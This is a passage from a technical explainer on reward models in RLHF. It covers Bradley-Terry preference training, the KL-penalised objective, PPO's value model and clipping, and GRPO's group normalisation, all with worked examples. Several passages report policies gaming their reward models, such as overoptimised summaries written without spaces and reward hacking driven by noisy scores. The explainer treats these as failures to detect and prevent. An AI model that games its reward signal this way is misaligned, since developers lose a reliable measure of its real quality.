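# Reward models in RLHF with PPO and GRPO: how they are used, what preference data and retraining cost, and whether written principles can replace them

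## What does a reward model do in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would pick. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used an early form of the method to train software to play Atari games, using people's choices between short clips of play.

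RLHF emerged for problems whose goal is hard to specify, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). For example, nobody has a formula for a tactful reply, but most people can say which of two replies is more tactful. RLHF needs only these comparisons from people.

### The three stages

The standard setup comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions.

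RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained language model continues text, so it may respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. Developers train it further on prompts paired with good answers, still by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), until it reliably answers instead of continuing the text. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this.

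Developers next train the reward model. They sample several answers to the same prompt, and people mark which are better. A prompt with two answers, one marked as better, is a preference pair, and the reward model is trained on many of these pairs. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for this step and asked their labellers to rank between four and nine answers to each. Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairs, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 of them.

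The last stage is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm uses the scores to update the language model's weights. During this stage, the language model is called the policy, and an answer sampled from it is called a rollout. InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts for this stage had no human labels.

Training recipes have become more complex since 2022, and preference training with a reward model is now one of several components. Lambert describes leading models that go through many rounds of training. For some of them, developers train separate specialist models and later merge them into one.

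RLHF uses a reward model to score rollouts mainly because there are too many for people to grade. Reinforcement learning often runs for thousands of batches or more, each containing newly generated text, and the weights cannot be updated until every answer has a score. A reward model trained on a fixed set of human comparisons can score all of that new text, which is why *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as proxies that reduce human involvement in training. The other reason is that many of the qualities developers want, such as warmth, clarity or a sensible choice of what to leave out, cannot be checked automatically.

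When a program can check the output, such as by running unit tests on code or comparing a maths answer with the known one, it can compute the reward and no preference data is needed. The same training algorithms work with rewards from a program or a reward model, and some recipes use both, including the final training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

### From a language model to a single number

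A language model ends in a layer that converts its internal state into a probability for every possible next token. To build a reward model, developers usually take the fine-tuned model and put a much smaller output in place of that layer: a linear head that gives one number. The head reads the hidden state (the vector of numbers that the network has computed) at the last token of the answer, by which point the network has processed the whole prompt and the whole answer. If $h$ is that vector, the score is just

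$$r_\phi(x,y) = w^\top h + b,$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and $\phi$ stands for all of the reward model's weights, including $w$ and $b$. Training adjusts the head and, typically, the network underneath it.

There is an obvious gap here. The head produces numbers, but people supplied only choices, and no label anywhere gives the correct score for an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, bridges it. Bradley-Terry assigns each item a positive strength $p_i$ and assumes that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any number, gives

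$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)}+e^{r_\phi(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training loss for one preference pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big),$$

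with $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one.

Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)=0.731$, so the model predicts that a labeller will pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$ if the labeller picks that answer and $-\log 0.269 = 1.313$ if they pick the other. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of 0.269 in the first case and 0.731 in the second, so a label that contradicts the prediction has almost three times as strong an effect on the scores. With a gap of 3, the predicted probability is 0.953, so a label that matches the prediction changes the scores very little.

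### What the score does not mean

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would have given the same prediction and the same loss. The zero point is arbitrary for each prompt separately, because the two answers in a pair always share a prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt, and subtracting 40 from every answer to another, leaves the loss on the whole dataset unchanged. The loss therefore does not make a 2 on a request for a poem better than a 1 on a tax question. A real network's scores may well be more comparable across prompts than this, but the training objective does not require it. Before reinforcement learning began, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores by a constant so that their labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

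For the same reason, a single score is not a probability that the answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that safety gates and other uses that need real confidence levels therefore require an extra calibration step to convert scores into probabilities.

Giving each answer a single score also assumes that preferences follow a consistent order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a set of preferences exactly when the log-odds of those preferences sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. If people on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits, and training produces compromise scores.

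Poor reward model fit can reveal inconsistent labels, but it doesn't reveal a consistent bias. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that if labellers systematically favour familiar formats or concise answers, Bradley-Terry scores can represent that bias perfectly. When the difference in format outweighs the difference in the quality labellers would see on careful reflection, the reward model ranks the worse answer higher while still agreeing with its labels. High accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore shows that a reward model predicts labellers' choices, but not that it measures what the developers intended.

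### The objective

Reinforcement learning starts from two copies of the fine-tuned model. One is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, whose weights $\theta$ will change. The other is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays frozen. The goal is a high average score without straying too far from the reference:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

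Here $D$ is the set of prompts. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Their product is the KL penalty. To estimate the divergence, the training code takes a rollout and subtracts each token's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the policy. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gave it 0.25, that token contributes $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, which lowers the reward by about 0.07 when $\beta = 0.1$. Single tokens can contribute negative amounts, but the average over the policy's rollouts is never below zero.

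The penalty is there because the score is only a proxy. Lambert writes in *Lecture 3* of the course accompanying his book that, without the penalty, the policy can find degenerate or repetitive outputs that the reward model scores highly. When a program checks the answers, there is less to exploit, so developers often weaken or remove the penalty. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the penalty also serves to keep the policy's answers varied and make the optimisation problem well-posed.

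The objective has a known exact solution, which shows what $\beta$ does:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its score. Take the two answers from before, scoring 1.2 and 0.2, and suppose the reference model finds them equally likely. With $\beta=1$ the ideal policy favours the better one by $e$ to 1, or 73% to 27%, which is the same split that the reward model predicts among labellers. With $\beta=0.1$ the ratio is $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to 1, and the lower-scoring answer all but disappears.

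In this formula, the arbitrary zero point of the scores does not affect the ideal policy, because a constant added to the scores of all answers to one prompt cancels against $Z(x)$. The scale of the scores does matter, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

### How the score changes the policy

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up every possible answer to the prompt, which is hopeless. Training therefore approaches the ideal policy in small steps, by a policy gradient. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the quantity to increase for one prompt is the average score $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Its gradient, using the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, is

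$$\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own rollouts, so a batch of rollouts is enough to estimate it. Lambert interprets the two factors inside the brackets as which action was taken and how good it was. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in weight space that makes this rollout more likely. The score determines how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one.

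The reward model contributes only a number to this expression. The algorithm never differentiates through the reward model, so the number could instead come from a program, a person or another language model.

Raw scores work poorly as the multiplier, however, because a real batch has only a handful of samples and the updates would be very noisy. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 are both positive, so the update would raise the probability of both rollouts, the better one by more. With enough samples this would still favor the better rollout, because probabilities must sum to one and the larger increase outweighs the smaller. Subtracting a baseline, the score expected from the policy on this prompt, reduces the noise. The result is called the advantage, and it measures how much better than expected the rollout was. If the policy's answers to the prompt average 0.7, the rollout that scored 1.2 has an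 advantage of +0.5, and the update raises the probability of its tokens. The rollout that scored 0.2 has an advantage of −0.5, so its tokens become less likely. A rollout that scored exactly 0.7 would have an advantage of zero and contribute nothing to the update.

Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt removes much of the noise without changing the average update. If the baseline accurately estimates the expected score, it also removes the arbitrary zero point, because any constant the reward model adds for a given prompt appears in both the score and the baseline and cancels.

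One of the main differences between the algorithms is how they estimate the expected score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network, the value model, to predict it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average score.

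## How does PPO turn the reward model's score into an update?

A reward model gives one number for a whole answer, but the update has to change the probability of each token in it. PPO uses a value model to give each token its own advantage. It also takes several gradient steps on each batch of rollouts, with a clipping rule to limit how much they change the policy. John Schulman and colleagues published the algorithm in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, and InstructGPT later made it the usual choice for RLHF. The value model is typically as large as the policy, so a run must hold four large models in memory.

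### From one score to a reward for every token

A training step starts with a batch of fresh rollouts and their scores. For each token, the training code also stores the log-probability under the policy that generated it, the log-probability under the reference model, and the value model's prediction. Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* of his course that these stored numbers stay fixed for the rest of the step, while the code recomputes the current policy's log-probabilities and the value model's predictions at every update.

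The code then combines the score and the KL penalty into one reward per token:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta\, k_t & \text{if } t<T,\\ r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\, k_T & \text{if } t=T,\end{cases} \qquad k_t=\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the answer, $T$ is the position of the last token, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the rollout. As before, $\beta$ is the KL coefficient and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. Only the last token, normally a special end-of-text token, receives that score. The other tokens receive only their share of the KL penalty, as *Back to Basics* (2024) explains.

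For example, suppose a three-token answer scores 1.0, with log-probability ratios $k_t$ of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 and $\beta=0.1$. The token rewards are −0.05, −0.02 and 1.01. The first token is penalized by 0.05 because the policy gives it about 1.65 times the probability that the reference model does. The third token is slightly less likely under the policy than under the reference model, so its reward is the score of 1.0 plus a bonus of 0.01.

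### From token rewards to advantages

The value model predicts the sum of the rewards still to come. Write $V(s_t)$ for its prediction just before token $t$, when the state $s_t$ consists of the prompt and the tokens so far. After the last token nothing is left to earn, so the value there is zero. PPO compares each prediction with the next one:

$$\delta_t = r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

This quantity, the temporal-difference error, is positive if things went better at token $t$ than the value model predicted. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the errors from token $t$ onwards, with less weight on later ones:

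$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

A discount $\gamma$ below 1 would make later rewards count for less. Almost all RLHF code sets $\gamma$ to 1, because the score applies to the whole answer and there is no reason to favour tokens near the end. The other parameter, $\lambda$, lies between 0 and 1 and is often 0.95.

Suppose the value model predicted 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for the three tokens:

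| Token | Log-ratio $k_t$ | Reward $r_t$ | Value $V(s_t)$ | Error $\delta_t$ | Advantage $\hat A_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.316 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.280 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 1.01 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.210 |

The calculation runs backwards, starting with the last advantage, which is 1.01 − 0.8 = 0.21. The second is 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.21 ≈ 0.280, and the first is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.280 ≈ 0.316. All three are positive because the answer did better at every point than the value model predicted.

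With $\lambda=0$, the advantages would be just the errors: 0.05, 0.08 and 0.21. Each token's credit would then depend entirely on the next prediction, so the value model's mistakes would directly affect the update. With $\lambda=1$, the advantages would be 0.34, 0.29 and 0.21, which is the reward received from each token onwards minus the prediction at that token. These don't depend on later predictions, but they are noisier because they include the randomness of every token sampled afterwards. A $\lambda$ of 0.95 gives advantages close to those for $\lambda=1$.

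Most implementations then whiten the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps the size of the updates steady from batch to batch. Whitening can change an advantage's sign. A batch containing only these three tokens would give about 1.08, 0.25 and −1.33, so the update would lower the last token's probability even though the answer scored higher than predicted. In a real batch, the average covers many answers, so whitening mostly compares them with each other.

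Adding each advantage to the value model's old prediction gives training targets of 0.916, 0.980 and 1.01 for the value model, which takes a regression step towards them.

### The clipped update

Generating rollouts is slow, so PPO commonly takes more than one gradient step on each batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of the token's current probability to its old one, and then limits how much a change in that ratio can raise the objective:

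$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The average is over the tokens in the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit, and $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.1 to 0.2.

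Suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$. The first token has an advantage of 0.316, so it contributes 0.316 to the objective at the start, when $\rho_t=1$. As its probability rises, its contribution grows until it is capped at 0.379, when $\rho_t=1.2$. If the old probability was 0.30, the cap applies from 0.36 upwards, where the token contributes no gradient to raise its probability further. A token with a negative advantage contributes no gradient to lower its probability once its ratio falls below 0.8.

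The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. Suppose updates for other tokens have pushed a good token's ratio down to 0.7. The unclipped term is then smaller, so the minimum selects it, and its gradient pushes the ratio back up. Clipping only blocks updates that would push a token's probability ratio further outside the clipping range. After the updates on a batch are finished, the new policy becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and generates the next rollouts.

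Clipping doesn't fully prevent large changes in the policy. It removes a token's own gradient, but all tokens share the same weights, so updates for other tokens can still push its probability past the limit. The limit also resets with every batch, so a token whose probability rises by the full 20% on each of 20 batches ends up 38 times as likely as it began. Only the KL penalty counteracts this gradual drift.

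Clipping also limits tokens unevenly within a single batch. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare a rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with a common one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. PPO clips the rare token because its ratio is 100, although its probability rose by less than one percentage point. The common token's probability fell by 19 percentage points, but PPO doesn't clip it because its ratio of 0.808 is just inside the usual range. Clipping therefore slows the learning of rare tokens and allows some of the changes most likely to destabilise training. Qi and colleagues propose limiting the change in probability directly.

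When PPO takes only one gradient step on the whole batch, every ratio is exactly 1 at the update, so clipping has no effect. Lambert notes that this is common practice with language models. In these runs, it is mainly the KL penalty that limits how far the model moves. Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, used four PPO passes per batch for its 8B and 70B models but only one at 405B, to keep training stable.

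### Why the value model is hard to train

In the robotics and game tasks PPO was developed on, rewards arrive throughout an episode. In RLHF, the KL penalties are small, and nearly all the information comes from the reward model's score at the last token. The value model has to predict that score from an unfinished answer, and it gets only one score from each rollout to learn from, however long the rollout is. The correct prediction also changes during training, because it depends on how the current policy would finish the answer.

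GAE adds to the difficulty because, with $\lambda$ below 1, the final score enters the value target for token $t$ with a weight of $\lambda^{T-t}$. At $\lambda=0.95$, that weight is about 8% fifty tokens before the end and 0.6% a hundred tokens before it. The rest of the target comes from the value model's own predictions, so the score affects the targets early in a long answer mostly indirectly, as better predictions spread backwards over many updates.

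The value model's starting weights can make this worse. InstructGPT set the convention of starting the value model from the reward model, and Tülu 3 followed it. But a reward model learns only from its score at the end of an answer, so it isn't trained to forecast that score from an unfinished answer. Starting from the reward model still seems natural because it already reads answers and outputs a number on the right scale. The usual alternative, starting from the fine-tuned language model with a random output head, makes early training less stable.

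*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts and prints a 1B reward model's output at each token of one summary. The output is −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end. If these outputs served as value predictions, the summary would seem to improve greatly as it went along. With $\lambda=1$ and no KL penalty, the second token would have an advantage of 0.65 − (−4.87) = 5.52, whether or not the summary was better than usual. This upward bias is largest for tokens near the start. Whitening can remove its average, but not its variation with position.

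Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that this bias can make training fail. They trained a 32B model to reason at length about competition maths. With the standard setup, the favoured early tokens led the policy to write shorter and shorter answers, and its accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition, was 5.6%. Training the value model beforehand, on answers from a frozen policy, raised this to 29.4%. Accuracy reached 41.9% when they also set $\lambda$ to 1 for the value model's targets, so that the score reaches every token at full strength, and to slightly less than 1 for the policy's advantages, to reduce noise. GRPO reached 35.8% in the same comparison. Pretraining the value model for 100 steps worked better than 50 or 150.

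These results come from very long answers and a rule that checks correctness, so they probably overstate the problem for ordinary RLHF. Huang and colleagues also started the value model from the reward model, and their PPO runs on summaries of at most 53 tokens mostly worked. Still, some warm-up is an easy precaution, and several teams build it in. *VAPO* (2025) keeps both of the fixes from the maths experiments. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a widely used training library, freezes the policy at first so that the value model can settle, and gives the value model a higher learning rate. How much higher can matter a lot. In *T1* (2026), a paper on agents that work in a computer terminal, raising the value model's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's increased its explained variance from −39 to 0.11. Explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a constant guess and negative for anything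 worse.

Another option is to train the reward model so that its outputs on unfinished answers forecast the final score, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) does. An ordinary reward model needed 20 to 30 PPO steps to become an accurate value model, while the new kind was accurate from the first step. One frozen copy could serve as both the reward model and the value model, which cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%, with similar scores at the end of training.

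It is less clear how much a typical value model contributes once it has settled. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (*Bringing Value Models Back*, 2026) trained value models from 0.6B to 14B parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy on maths problems. The larger models were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and results at every size varied sharply over ten random seeds. Shan and colleagues suspect that a single pass through the network can't do the computation the task needs, and they got better predictions by letting the value model reason in text first. *Hista and Numca* (2026) found that PPO's value predictions shrink towards the average reward for the prompt. If so, PPO trains an extra network to learn roughly what GRPO gets by averaging the rewards of a few samples. Tone or helpfulness may well be easier to predict from half an answer than the outcome of an unfinished proof,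 but these two studies don't test that.

### Details that decide whether a run works

**Centring and normalising scores.** An accurate baseline cancels any constant added to the scores, so centring matters mostly at the start of training, before the value model is accurate, and wherever the code adds fixed rewards of its own. Huang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries scored zero on average, much as InstructGPT did.

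Papers disagree on whether to rescale the scores as well. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) normalises them with a running mean and variance and clips the extremes. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) calls normalisation necessary for stable training, though its reward model scores segments of an answer, which is a harder case. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) skips normalisation and finds PPO robust to reward models with very different score ranges.

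Huang and colleagues tested one version of rescaling, which divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. The policy trained with it wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, but at equal length it did about as well as the policy trained without it. This is weak evidence that rescaling does harm, because GPT-3.5 may be biased toward longer summaries. Rescaling looks optional for a reward model that scores whole answers, provided the KL coefficient suits the range of the scores.

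**Masking padding.** Answers in a batch differ in length, so the code fills out the shorter ones with padding tokens and uses a mask to exclude those tokens from every sum. Mistakes here are hard to spot because training continues as if nothing were wrong. Lambert's examples include placing the score at the end of the padded row instead of on the last real token, including the prompt in the loss, and counting KL penalties from the padding in the returns.

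Huang and colleagues also warn against the common practice of using the end-of-text token as padding. The padding mask then also hides the real end token during supervised fine-tuning, so the model never learns to stop. They also turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, two passes over the same text give different log-probabilities, so the KL estimate is unreliable and the ratios differ from 1 before any update.

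Developers cap the length of rollouts, so some answers are cut off before they produce an end token. The reward model was not trained on unfinished answers, so its scores for them mean little. Developers usually replace these scores with a fixed penalty, which also discourages rambling. Huang and colleagues use −1, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* uses −10.

The right penalty for an unfinished answer depends on what ordinary answers score. Two summaries from the 1B model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned score −3.4 and −4.0 under their largest reward model, so giving unfinished answers a score of −1 would reward a policy at that level for not finishing.

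Lambert gives 0.01 to 0.1 as a typical range for the KL coefficient, and Huang and colleagues used 0.05. A PPO run in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), with an open 8B reward model, kept it fixed at 0.001. Yuan and colleagues, whose reward came from a rule-based check, set it to zero. These numbers are hard to compare because the scale of the reward scores matters as much as the coefficient.

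Two of the 1B runs by Huang and colleagues drifted to a KL divergence of about 50 and 85 from the fine-tuned model. At a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty for this drift is 2.5 and 4.25 points of score. Both policies raised their scores by more than this, partly by writing summaries without spaces. The combined reward therefore rose, as PPO intends, but the policies were overoptimised: the judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. A chart of the reward would not have revealed this problem, but reading samples or checking the total KL divergence against a limit would have.

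### Where PPO with a learned reward is still used

PPO is no longer the default. Shan and colleagues write that PPO-style methods have "fallen out of favor" because accurate value models are difficult and expensive to train. Value models now appear mostly in work on reasoning and agents, such as *T1* and *S3AC* (2026), which includes a run at 397B parameters. Developers who use a learned reward may pair it with a different algorithm. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, trains against a reward model with GRPO and leaves that stage until last so that the policy has less time to exploit the reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained without any reward model, because a program can check the answer to every prompt and noise from a learned reward "could dominate the gradient signal".

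The best-documented commercial use is at Meta. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a 7B model that suggests variations of an advertiser's text. The preference pairs came from past ads that differed only in wording, with the version that drew more clicks per view marked as better. The team trained a reward model on these pairs and ran PPO with a KL penalty and a length penalty, without which the policy wrote ads that were too long. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers in early 2024, click-through rates were 6.7% higher than with a model trained only to imitate good ads (p = 0.03). This is unusually strong evidence because the test measured clicks from thousands of real users, not reward model scores. However, the task was narrow and the texts were short, which makes it easiest for the value model to predict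 rewards.

PPO with a learned reward also serves as a baseline for newer methods in 2026 research. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, using a 32B reward model given a written principle about helpfulness. PPO raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, from 2.8% to 7.5%, and its score on the conversation test MT-Bench from 4.66 to 6.35 out of 10. The paper's proposed method reached 8.1% and 6.91.

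## How does GRPO use the score, and what does it demand of the reward model?

GRPO replaces PPO's value model with the average score of several answers to the same prompt. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), partly to save the memory that a value model takes up, and used it to train a 7B model to solve maths problems.

GRPO has no value model, so its update depends on how the scores of the answers to one prompt compare with each other. The reward model must therefore distinguish between several answers from the same policy, which are often very similar.

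### From a group of scores to an advantage

For each prompt $x$, the policy writes $G$ answers, which together form a group. The reward model gives them the scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is about 0.71, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the last, while the middle two contribute nothing.

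Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If an answer opens well but ends with a blunder, GRPO penalizes the opening as much as the blunder. This partly averages out over many groups, because an opening that is equally common in good and bad answers is rewarded about as often as it is penalized.

The objective otherwise looks much like PPO's:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\big(c_{i,t}-\beta\, d_{i,t}\big)\right].$$

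Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $c_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term for token $t$ of that answer, with the same probability ratio and clipping range but with $\hat A_i$ as the advantage. The last term, $d_{i,t}$, is an estimate of the KL divergence at that token:

$$d_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1,$$

where both probabilities are for token $t$ of answer $i$. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the estimate is $0.5+0.69-1=0.19$. The plain log-ratio that PPO uses would be 0.69. Both estimates have the same average over the policy's own samples, but this one is never negative.

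PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it directly in the loss. Shao and colleagues did this to keep the advantage calculation simple. This placement also makes $\beta$ easier to reuse with another reward model, because GRPO scales the advantages in each group to a standard deviation of 1. A given $\beta$ therefore has the same strength whether the raw scores differ by 0.1 or by 10.

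In the original GRPO experiments, the policy wrote 64 answers to each question, of up to 1,024 tokens each, and the KL coefficient was 0.04. The policy took only one gradient step on each batch, so clipping had no effect. The questions were all about maths, but a learned reward model scored the answers. Its training labels depended on whether answers were correct. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

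Training mostly made the model more consistent. When it answered each question many times, its majority answer was right more often than before, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not improve. This fits how GRPO works, since it can only reinforce answers that already appear in a sampled group.

Shao and colleagues also tried a process reward model, which scores a solution at the end of each step. GRPO normalises these scores over all the steps in the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step onwards. Suppose the steps of one solution score 0.9 and 0.8, and those of another score 0.9 and 0.2. The steps of the better solution get advantages of 1.03 and 0.34, and those of the worse solution get −1.03 and −1.71. The first steps have the same score, but the one in the worse solution gets a negative advantage because of the low score that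 follows it. On a 1.3B model, scoring steps worked better than scoring whole answers on both maths benchmarks. Step scoring is harder to apply to a letter or a piece of advice, which has no obvious steps.

### What normalising does to the scores

In GRPO, scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 give the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0, or 102, 101, 101 and 100. The reward's scale and zero point don't affect the advantages, so GRPO doesn't need the centring and rescaling that some PPO implementations use. This suits a reward model trained on preference pairs, which only learns how answers to the same prompt compare.

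In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a score gap predicts how often labellers will prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 2 predicts 88% of the time, while a gap of 0.2 predicts 55%. GRPO discards this information and makes an equally strong update in both cases. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that only the order matters in a group of two, because the better answer always gets +1 and the other always gets −1. Larger groups keep some information about the relative distances between scores, but not about whether all the scores were close together.

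Small, noisy differences in score can therefore have large effects. If a reward model scores four equally good answers at 1.03, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, their advantages are 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07, so the policy learns to prefer the first answer even though it is no better than the others.

If a program had marked all four answers as correct, the scores would be equal, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain no wrong answer. The GRPO variant DAPO filters out such groups because they waste computation. Exact ties are rare with a learned reward model, so even a group of equally good answers usually produces a full-sized update from noise in the scores. Ties do occur with judges that give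 whole-number marks.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as the answer's true quality plus random noise. On that assumption, dividing by the standard deviation does little harm when quality varies much more than the noise, but a lot when the answers are close in quality. The paper's experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with an open 8B reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, the model's length-controlled win rate was 52.6% without the division and 48.7% with it. On the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2, the win rates were 68.1% without it and 61.1% with it, though their error ranges overlap slightly. The division made little difference on maths problems marked right or wrong.

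In the same experiment, GRPO made the model's answers less varied as a side effect. On a test of variety, the model gave an average of 5.28 distinct answers per prompt before training and 2.08 after. Removing the division barely changed this, with the average still falling to 2.28.

Amplified noise doesn't always ruin a run. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains models to recommend items, the reward was the share of people who had named an item. If one list in a group contained an item that only one person in 40 had named, it could earn the same advantage as if all 40 had named that item. One run diverged, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But another model trained normally with the same kind of reward once answer length was controlled, and dividing by the group's standard deviation helped it. In image generation, *Pref-GRPO*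 (2025) also traces reward hacking to amplified noise. The reward model gave similar images nearly identical scores, and training exploited the tiny gaps.

Outliers cause the opposite problem. If three good answers score 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 and a cut-off answer gets a fixed penalty of −10, the advantages are 0.62, 0.58, 0.54 and −1.73. The policy learns to finish its answers but learns almost nothing about which finished answer is best. A penalty that is harmless in PPO may therefore be too large for GRPO. The code can use a smaller penalty or leave cut-off answers out of the group.

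### Accuracy is not enough

GRPO needs a reward model that ranks answers to the same prompt correctly and gives them scores that differ by more than its own noise. Developers usually measure only the ranking, as accuracy on held-out preference pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that accuracy alone can be a poor guide to how well a policy will learn.

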